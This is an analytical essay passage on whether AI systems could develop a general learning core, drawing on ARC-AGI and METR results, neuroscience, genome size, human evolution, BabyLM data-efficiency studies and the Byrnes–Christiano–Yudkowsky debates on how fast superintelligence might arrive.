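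A common factor could also miss a core. Principal components describe differences between models, so they don't capture an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. If none of the models could learn a new job as a person does, a single factor could still explain all the variation in their scores.

### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

A more direct approach is to give models problems they cannot have practised. Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new skills rather than the skills it already has, and the ARC Prize foundation now maintains them. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has two or three pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to complete a pattern by adding its mirror image. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid,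 getting every cell right.

The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during a 2024 contest (ARC Prize, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with the same format but harder rules. The first version was designed to challenge deep learning, and the second to challenge reasoning models.

In June 2025, Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model had scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks. The model briefly looked like a very small general reasoner. Its design was loosely based on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. The network produced an answer, determined whether to stop, and if not, fed its work back into itself for another round.

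In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on those from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also removed the model's parts one by one to see which mattered. The brain-like design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points. The repeated rounds mattered much more, and training with eight rounds instead of one doubled the score.

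Sapient had trained the network on the example pairs, though not the answers, of the same puzzles it would later have to solve. In the most revealing test, ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training set, and the score on the public puzzles fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. The network had therefore learned most of what it needed from each puzzle's own examples, and rather little about solving puzzles in general. When it had to give an answer, it saw the new grid without the examples, plus an identification number that it had learned to associate with a rule.

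*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the idea into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it, the network keeps a current answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times using the question and the answer, then updates the answer using the notes, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

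Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public version of the Tiny Recursive Model that solved 40 per cent of 400 puzzles. When they replaced the puzzles' identification numbers with blank or random ones, the model solved none. Voting among its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones, added more than ten percentage points to its score. The model reached 38 per cent after the first round of updates, so when answering it did little of the long recursive reasoning that its name suggests.

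Neither trained network is a general reasoner, because neither can handle a new puzzle without more training. Their training methods are more impressive. They found many of the hidden rules from a few examples each, without pretraining on text, and ARC Prize paid only about $1.50 per puzzle to train and run the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Part of this efficiency came from the designers, who knew that rotating a grid or swapping its colours usually leaves the rule intact and used these symmetries to create more examples, but bookkeeping and surgery lack such convenient symmetries.

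### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the version of 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the controls do. The player has to find out by acting, build up an idea of how the game works and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different results for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. They depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game:

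| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories to fit its context.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. This is a good reason not to attribute the 99.9 per cent to the model alone. But the adapter doesn't contain the rules of the games. It lets Astra keep what it has already worked out, and a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also do worse. The gap suggests that Astra's difficulty with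 the standard harness comes more from keeping track of a long game than from discovering the rules.

Both results come from the same model, so the gap between them does not measure progress over time. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retained reasoning and compression tripled Sol's score. Strands Agents, which develops another harness, claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with that harness and 30.16 per cent without it. No independent group has confirmed this, and a harness can do more than preserve memory, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to Opus 5.

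Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median for members of the public who completed the level. This matters because low sample efficiency has been one of the main reasons to think current models lack a core. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

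The result is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce a learned procedure for mastering something new. Astra wrote itself a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, which looks more like forming a theory than recalling a pattern. But the games all have fixed rules, definite goals and a similar format. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar invented games, in which case only the details of these would be new to it. ARC Prize counts the result as progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

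### How uneven abilities are

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days (METR, 2026).

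METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine benchmarks from other fields:

| Domain | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

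A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. Computer use was therefore about two years behind software and improving at a similar pace. If a core had already formed, it should have closed the gap faster, unless something else was holding the models back. Clumsy tools may have held them back, since inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in 75 per cent of the failures examined on one of the two computer-use benchmarks.

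These estimates are rough. METR had no human timings for many of the tasks and often had only an overall score for each model. Its sample also left out most of the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones because they are cheap to run and score, so developers can train on similar tasks.

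Abilities are uneven within a single field too. Among METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The length of a task therefore only partly predicts whether a model can do it. METR also found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. This is roughly what one would expect if models were best at work that can be checked during reinforcement learning.

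By 2026 it had become harder to measure the strongest models, even in software. In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with error bars from under 2 hours to more than 20. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. A harder coding test, MirrorCode, requires a model to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model had scored 56 per cent by July.

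Uneven scores can be misleading, as OpenAI's experience with Sol shows. The company credited Sol with solving longstanding problems in mathematics and was puzzled that it did so badly at simple games. Two changes to how Sol kept its memory tripled its game score, though the failure had looked like a deep gap in its abilities. A model could have a general core and still score unevenly because of poor vision, clumsy controls or a short memory.

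### What would tell a core from wide coverage

To tell whether a finished model has a general core or only wide coverage, researchers could measure how fast it improves in a subject it was not trained for. A model with only wide coverage should start badly and improve little with practice unless it gets new training data. A model with a core might start just as badly, but it would then improve about as fast as a capable person, in one unrelated subject after another.

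Suppose researchers invent an accounting system with its own rules after a model's training has ended. They give the manual to the model and to newly hired clerks, let both work for a month with the same corrections, and count the errors each week. They then repeat the test with an unfamiliar laboratory instrument and a made-up legal code. If the model's errors fell as quickly as the clerks' in all three, the wide coverage of its training data would be a poor explanation for its improvement. Success in only one would be much weaker evidence, since that subject might resemble something in the training data.

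Epoch AI suggests an easier test: find a benchmark that measures an unusual ability and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. If they did, even though no developer had worked on that ability, this would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders cannot be sure what is unusual for a model whose training data they have not seen. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, because those on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

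ARC-AGI-3 measures learning speed in the right way but covers only one kind of environment. In July 2026, before Astra's release, Epoch AI added EBR-bench, a complex board game on which AI systems struggled to learn from experience. If a model that masters the ARC games in fewer moves than people also improved quickly at EBR-bench, without special training for it, that would be a modest sign of a general method. If it kept making the same mistakes, its speed at the ARC games would look more like familiarity with their format.

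## What brains and human evolution show about a core

People learn new jobs without anyone redesigning their brains, which makes the brain the obvious place to look for a general core. Byrnes relies on it in *Foom & Doom 1*, where his argument has roughly four premises:

1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections.
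2. The genome that specifies the brain is small, so the algorithm can't be very complicated.
3. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
4. A single brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets.

If all four are true, a fairly simple algorithm can master subjects that played no part in its evolution. Byrnes also claims that language models lack such an algorithm, but that does not follow from these four points, and he does not defend it in that essay.

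### How uniform the cortex is

Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He admits that nobody knows how these units work. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use.

The idea of a common algorithm goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation on different inputs. Some experiments support him. Mriganka Sur's group redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex takes part in reading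 Braille.

But the cortex is not perfectly uniform. The fourth layer is thick in the visual cortex and barely present in the areas that control movement. Studies of gene activity find the same broad classes of cell throughout the human cortex, but in different proportions, and the main visual area also has some types of its own. The rewired ferrets' maps of visual features were less orderly than normal ones. The evidence fits a common plan with local adjustments better than identical copies of one circuit. An engineer who discovered the plan but not the adjustments might build a system that learns rather badly.

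A bigger problem with inferring a general core from the cortex is that mice also have a six-layered cortex. If the common plan is the core, then the core is much older than human intelligence, and something else has to explain why only people do science. A laboratory that discovered the cortical algorithm might at first have only a system about as capable as a mouse. It could enlarge that system much faster than evolution enlarged brains, though, so this stage might not last long.

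Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their abilities to innate structure rather than clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, before either has had time to learn by trial and error. Zador thinks evolution has selected rules for wiring the brain that leave it nearly ready to perform such tasks. If he is right, a programmer who copied the learning but started from random connections would miss what makes animals so efficient.

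Zador's examples weaken Byrnes's argument less than they seem to, because walking and similar reflexes depend heavily on the spinal cord and older parts of the brain. The cortex could still start out nearly blank. Evolution cannot have built in skills for writing software, which nobody did until the last century. But it may have built in expectations about objects, space, quantities and other people, which could help with almost every later subject. If so, people would learn quickly because of both their starting structure and their learning rule, and a core would have to include both.

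### What the genome can and cannot limit

The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters. There are four possible letters, so each pair carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome carries at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of it seems to do little. If a tenth matters, that leaves about 78 megabytes to specify the brain and the rest of the body.

Zador used similar arithmetic to show that the genome cannot contain a wiring diagram of the brain. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. Listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

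| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the human genome | 78 megabytes |
| Whole human genome | 775 megabytes |
| GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each | 350,000 megabytes |
| List of every connection in a human brain | 460 million megabytes |

The genome must instead contain general rules for growing connections and for changing them with experience. The complexity of the learning rule is therefore at most 775 megabytes, plus whatever it takes to describe the chemistry that reads the genome. This chemistry acts as the programming language does in Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody knows how much of it a computer version of the rule would need to reproduce.

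This upper limit is loose. At 40 characters a line, 78 megabytes is about 2 million lines of code, and a program that long could contain hundreds of specialised mechanisms of the kind Pinker describes. The genome is too small for evolution to have specified an adult's knowledge in detail, but its size doesn't show that the learning rule is compact enough for a small team to discover.

The genome also does not limit what a person can learn. It fixes how the brain starts and how experience changes it, but what the person learns comes from the world. Someone who memorises a telephone directory gains information that is not in their DNA. Similarly, a few thousand lines of code can train a network with hundreds of gigabytes of parameters, because the extra information comes from the training data. We cannot tell from the genome how much data a learning rule of a given length will need.

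Comparing human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter limit on what changed. They differ in about 35 million single letters, and a compact list of these differences would take roughly 40 megabytes. About half arose on the human side, and most of those probably have no effect. Leaving aside longer insertions and deletions, the genetic changes that produced humans from our common ancestor with chimpanzees therefore take up at most about 20 megabytes.

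A small genetic change could still have had a large effect, either by adding something new to the learning algorithm or only by letting brain cells divide a few more times before birth, which would greatly increase the number of neurons. To tell which happened, we have to compare brains across species.

### Bigger brains or better algorithms

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier, smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also doesn't identify what evolution was improving at each step.

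Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed that question in a 2021 conversation with Cotra. Yudkowsky asked why elephants had not become intelligent first, if adding neurons or connections was enough. Elephants have larger brains than people. Extra brain tissue would take a smaller share of their food, and their young would not need a dangerously large head at birth. Large dinosaurs should have had the same advantages earlier. He inferred that our ancestors had better neural algorithms, which made additional brain tissue more useful to them.

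Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and people was mainly size, or more of the same changes that had already been happening in primates. He pointed out that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals. Brains had been growing quickly in both primates and birds, so whatever started the process was in place long before people appeared. He thought elephants, if left alone, would probably have produced a much smarter descendant within 100 million years, but primates did so first.

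He also tried to predict the gap from differences in brain size among people. Extending the relationship between brain size and IQ down to a chimpanzee's brain gives an IQ of about 40, four standard deviations below the human average, which he found roughly believable. Yudkowsky objected that many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains rather than small ones, so they don't show how a healthy but smaller human brain would perform. That seems a serious weakness in the comparison, which also extends the trend far beyond the range of human brain sizes it was based on.

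Yudkowsky and Christiano turned out to be closer than their opening positions suggested. Yudkowsky thought that about 95 per cent of the relevant improvements should already have existed in the last common ancestor of people and chimpanzees. Christiano would accept that one important design change separated people from ancestors with brains a third of the size, if perhaps ten similar changes had come earlier. His example of such a change was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers. By then Yudkowsky was no longer sure what they disagreed about.

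### What animal brains show

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman cites data showing that primate brains pack neurons much more efficiently than rodent brains. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, so ten times as many neurons need a brain about 40 times as heavy. In primates the power is about 1.1, so the brain needs to be only about 13 times as heavy. Birds also pack their neurons densely. Signals travel shorter distances in a compact brain, so it can also think faster.

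An elephant's brain weighs about 2.5 times as much as a human brain and has three times as many neurons. But about 98 per cent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control fine movement, and the elephant may need so many to control its trunk. The human cortex weighs half as much as an elephant's but has three times as many neurons, because they are packed more densely.

This is good evidence for Christiano's view, although it means the relevant innovation was more in hardware than in sheer size. It does not show that neuron counts explain everything, since blue whales have close to the human total, according to Shulman, but do not appear to be nearly as intelligent.

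Shulman also suggested that elephants gain less from being clever. He said that measured intelligence correlates at about 0.6 or more with success in jobs such as science and medicine, but only about 0.2 in simple manual work. For a grazing animal without hands, the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05, which would make extra intelligence four to ten times less valuable.

This accounts for much of Yudkowsky's puzzle but perhaps not all of it. An elephant is about 40 times as heavy as a person and, because energy use grows roughly as mass to the power of 3/4, uses about 16 times as much energy. An extra 20 watts for its brain, about what a human brain uses, would therefore take one-sixteenth the share of its energy that it would take of a person's. Even if the benefit were only a tenth as large as for a person, the elephant would still gain somewhat more relative to the share of energy used. Shulman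 had once shared Yudkowsky's worry, and said that the explanations he found were "still not fully satisfying".

Among people, brain volume correlates with cognitive ability at only 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Shulman thinks harmful mutations explain some of the rest. Other differences might come from how long childhood lasts, what people pay attention to and how motivated they are to follow a chain of thought. He compares these to the amount of training data and the choice of rewards in machine learning. On this account, evolution could have produced human intelligence by adjusting several quantities, without a new algorithm at the last step.

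Cotra suggested that if the key innovation came before apes existed, its counterpart in AI might be the invention of neural networks decades ago, or of backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter affects the error. AI would then already be in the long period of scaling. One commenter thought that Cotra had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky would expect further innovations during human evolution, including the one that let the same mind make a handaxe and later a spaceship. Neuron counts cannot decide between these accounts, because they measure how much hardware a brain has, not which learning rule it runs.

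### Culture as an explanation

Anatomically modern people lived for at least 200,000 years before anyone farmed. They then developed farming, science and rockets quickly, probably without a large change in the brain. Culture is the most plausible explanation, because each generation could start with what earlier ones had learned.

Ngo made this point against Yudkowsky in 2021. He had once been fairly convinced by the argument that AI would take off suddenly because humans had done so. After looking into the details, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump, and that AI would not repeat this shift. An AI learns from human writing, so it has much of our accumulated culture from the start. He added that culture had been a sharp threshold for humans only because they had no other intelligent species to learn from.

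Quintin Pope makes a similar argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where a "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in general ability. Animals could pass on to their young very little of what they learned in their lifetimes. Once people could pass on large amounts of knowledge, their abilities grew much faster. Pope thinks this explains the whole jump, and he sees no reason to expect other learning systems to jump in the same way.

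This explains why progress was so fast after culture began to accumulate, but not why culture accumulated only in people. Some difference in the brain had to come first, because learning from others isn't enough. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and some groups of chimpanzees teach or copy ways of cracking nuts, yet neither has built up anything like a technology. Exposure to human culture isn't enough either. Psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s raised chimpanzees in their own homes, and the animals learned almost no speech. Chimpanzees in later studies learned many signs but little grammar.

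A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether any simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If not, there is a fairly sharp transition between chimpanzee-like and human-like minds, and neural networks may go through one too as they grow. If a simple change would work, evolution had probably just not been selecting for culture. In that case, whether AI makes a similar jump depends on whether developers also leave simple, powerful changes untried. Christiano's view that progress will be gradual fits this second possibility, since developers have strong commercial reasons to try such changes.

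Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that AI would have advantages people lacked. Human brains cannot join together into a larger brain, but developers can give an AI more and more computing power. Ngo answered that it was hard to make the networks of 2021 use extra computing power while running. Reasoning models have since made this much easier. Yudkowsky had also observed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people gained farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI might use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

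He also argued that people expect AI to develop smoothly because they don't yet know its history and so imagine a simple one. Human history turned out to contain a threshold, he said, and the history of AI will probably contain some too. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it gives no indication of where the thresholds are. One could easily occur within a product that companies already sell, as the appearance of in-context learning in GPT-3 did.

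Access to human culture could also make the arrival of a core more abrupt. If a new kind of system learned as efficiently as a person, it could read what people have written instead of rediscovering it. It might go from unimpressive to expert in many fields within months, where our ancestors took tens of thousands of years. Ngo's argument therefore removes one reason to expect a jump, but a jump could still happen if the missing piece is an algorithm that existing models don't have.

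### Words heard and words read

A child learns to speak fluently from about 100 million words or fewer. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), developers typically train current language models on trillions of words. Ten trillion words is about 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see how much it learns.

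The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories, but competitors may choose their own. Many tests pair sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

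*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new network designs and training objectives worked best. Using a curriculum was the most popular approach but was less effective. One winner was a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words over several passes instead of always predicting the next word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the winner of the 10-million-word category on language tasks, a model that changes how it chooses which words to hide as training goes on.

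The 2026 round covers English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May the best score posted in the round's multilingual category on BLiMP, the main English test of grammatical pairs, was 80.75 per cent. This is an interim result from one category, so it may not be the best possible with 100 million words.

Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first challenge that a model can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a humanlike way. For example, models trained on this much text still only partly learn how "what" in "What did she buy?" stands in for a missing object, and they often fail to apply the pattern to new constructions. Even so, models must be using most of the trillions of words in ordinary pretraining to learn something other than basic grammar.

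Training on far more text than a child hears helps language models learn from context. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test models by giving them instructions or examples in the prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability did not develop robustly with limited data. They cite earlier work on induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it. These circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as much text as a child hears.

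A core could be a learned reasoning procedure, so it matters how much text a model needs to learn one. With present methods, even a simple form of learning on the spot requires 5 billion tokens of training text, more than a person hears in childhood. But that is a tiny part of a frontier model's training data, so it hardly slows developers down.

Test results are mixed on how efficiently models learn after training. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but other systems struggled with the board game EBR-bench. Like the models, the people in such comparisons have already learned a great deal, since an adult who picks up a new game in ten minutes has spent decades learning about games, pictures and goals.

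### What evolution and the senses add

A common objection is that counting words ignores most of the data behind a person's abilities, because children also learn by seeing, hearing, touching and acting. If each eye sends about a megabyte a second to the brain, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received over 100 trillion bytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, come to 60 trillion bytes, so the child has received more raw data than that text contains.

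But raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information. One moment's view of a room is nearly the same as the next, and neither teaches much about a subject such as accounting. Children born blind learn to speak fluently, so learning language evidently doesn't require all that visual data. The BabyLM results give little support to the idea that pictures would make up for missing words. Competitors could train on captioned images as well as text, but nobody beat the organisers' own models in that category in 2024, and Charpentier and colleagues found such models still hard to train in 2025. Captioned photographs are very unlike a child's life, though. A child can pick something up, drop it and ask what it is, and this control over what to learn next may matter more than the images.

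Evolution is the other possible source of hidden data, as Amodei's comparison with pretraining suggests. It tested a vast number of brains over hundreds of millions of years, but the results had to pass through the genome, which holds less than a four-hundredth as much information as GPT-3's parameters. So evolution cannot have given babies anything like a pretrained model's store of facts and patterns.

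Evolution could pass on a good learning rule, a useful starting structure and a set of drives, such as curiosity and an interest in faces. These may have taken an enormous amount of trial and error to find, so the objection is a good reason to think a comparable rule would be hard to discover from scratch, but a weaker reason to think a machine using such a rule would need trillions of words. Every newborn benefits from evolution's search without repeating it, and a developer who could write down the same rule would too.

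## How a general core might be discovered

A small group might discover how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person through a decisive new idea. Companies might instead steadily improve present methods until they become a general core, or AI systems might search for one themselves.

### A new idea from a small group

Byrnes expects a small group to find the core. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he offers these guesses, made in June 2025:

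| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Time until the new kind of AI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware needed for training | About one gaming graphics card |

He uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He cites an estimate of millions of person-years for the same step. The estimate comes from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

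Byrnes thinks most of the work lies in getting a brain-like system to do anything that language models can't already do, and his figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the research after that point. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but it is unclear how they would go far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding gradually, as DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. Once it could do those things, more training and a little more research would take it past people.

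He also asks what could slow the system's progress at that point. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Progress would be gradual only if some other obstacle allowed impressive performance but took hundreds of person-years to remove, and Byrnes can't think of one. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which he expects to become much more useful once somebody understands the brain's method in outline.

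He bases the hardware estimate on his views about which computations the brain performs. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22. An H100, a common data-centre chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed would need about 23 days. This is roughly consistent with his guess of a couple of weeks, although he says somebody with a single gaming card might need many months.

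A group with such small costs would not need customers, so Byrnes expects little or no commercial use of brain-like AI before it becomes superintelligent, except perhaps in robotics. Language models could be cheap and widespread by then, but the core itself would have had almost no economic effect.

### Would someone have found it already?

Companies and universities have spent a great deal on machine learning, so it may seem unlikely that they have all missed a much better method. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

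The suitcase and the bat are weak precedents, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. The chain reaction is a better one, but physicists could not have produced it much earlier because they lacked the theory behind it. Byrnes replies that AI may also be missing a piece of theory. He points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof could still be short. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples show that an undiscovered core is possible, but Byrnes's main reason for thinking one exists is still the human cortex.

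In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argued that without the success of language models, we would have no compelling reason to expect a new method within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford the right experiments. A human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Someone who had the right idea in 2010 could not have tested it on that scale.

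Byrnes's own figures weaken this otherwise good explanation for the delay. If one gaming card is nearly enough for a core, thousands of researchers have had enough computing power for years, so a lack of hardware doesn't easily explain why nobody has found one.

A third commenter suspected that people have already found much of the general core. Several designs that differ from the transformer now perform about as well, but none is much better. He inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could come from the whole approach. That seems right, because the designs all learn from similar data in a similar way, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how well a system that learned differently would perform.

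### Whether a weaker version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, made the most detailed reply to Byrnes. He expects any new method to appear first in an inefficient form, probably combined with language models, and to need a large cluster of chips. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more hardware would have trained a system that could automate large parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple core would necessarily be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers took many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems.

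Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether imitation would help a brain-like system. Byrnes gives the example of Alice, who hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and would normally ask what he means. He thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation arose would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answers that the brain's algorithm would not have to use imitation directly, because developers would only need some way to get value from the huge amount of human data they already have. Greenblatt's position is easier to believe, because any workable combination of the algorithm and the data would do, and companies would have a strong reason to look for one.

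Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each innovation in the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. If there were 20 such innovations, a developer who had found half might have an AI that was very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled person, and finding the rest could take a long time.

The reply was that people don't have to rediscover the parts in the order evolution added them. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that also worked, but if someone takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece, the copy may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that incomplete versions would exist but thinks they would look unimpressive beside language models.

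If he is right, better language models would reduce the warning people get from a rival method, because the rival would have to be more capable, and so closer to superintelligence, before people took an interest in it. But better language models also do more paid work, which makes large economic effects more likely to come first.

### Steady improvement of present methods

Christiano expects new technologies to start small and grow into industries. In 2021 he argued that a new idea usually performs worse than the existing technology at first. In a large field, people notice it and invest heavily before it catches up, as they did with solar power, digital computers and deep learning. Forecasters can then track the performance of both technologies and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. A private project can still surprise outsiders, for instance by doing 20 person-years of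 work before announcing anything, but the surprise gets smaller relative to the field as the field grows.

Cotra explained the view with the Wright brothers' first flight, at Kitty Hawk in 1903. Powered flight arrived suddenly, but it took decades of investment before aircraft changed how people travelled. On Christiano's view, AI has already had its first flight, which Cotra suggested was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012. For Yudkowsky, the first flight is AGI. Earlier machines did not fly and then one did, and he thought nobody could have predicted that by studying the travel industry.

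A critic of Christiano's model objected that its predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. In 1903 flight was a fairly crowded field if it included balloons and airships, but much less crowded if it included only heavier-than-air machines. After any breakthrough, one could say the discoverers had been working in a neglected field of their own. The critic also thought that new ideas tend to change the slope of progress rather than produce an immediate jump, so extrapolation would work well until the next important idea.

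Computer chips improved steadily for decades through a series of separate techniques, each of which helped for a while and then reached its limit. New ideas can therefore be essential to progress without disturbing the overall trend, though a single idea could still be large enough to break it.

Hanson expected gradual progress for a different reason. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a mind's power comes mostly from *content*, a vast number of small pieces of knowledge and technique, rather than from its overall architecture. On this view, one team would find it hard to gather content faster than the rest of the world combined, and teams could trade it with one another. Language models are partial evidence for his view, because the same design becomes far more capable when it learns from more text. But they acquire this content through one fairly simple training method, which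 is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

Carl Shulman added that he already expected progress to speed up sharply as AI systems started to improve chips and software, so an abrupt leap in algorithms would be a further surprise. Anyone who expects both at about the same time has to explain why they should coincide. Byrnes can avoid this problem, because he thinks a brain-like system would become superintelligent quickly even without improving itself.

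### AlphaGo and other jumps

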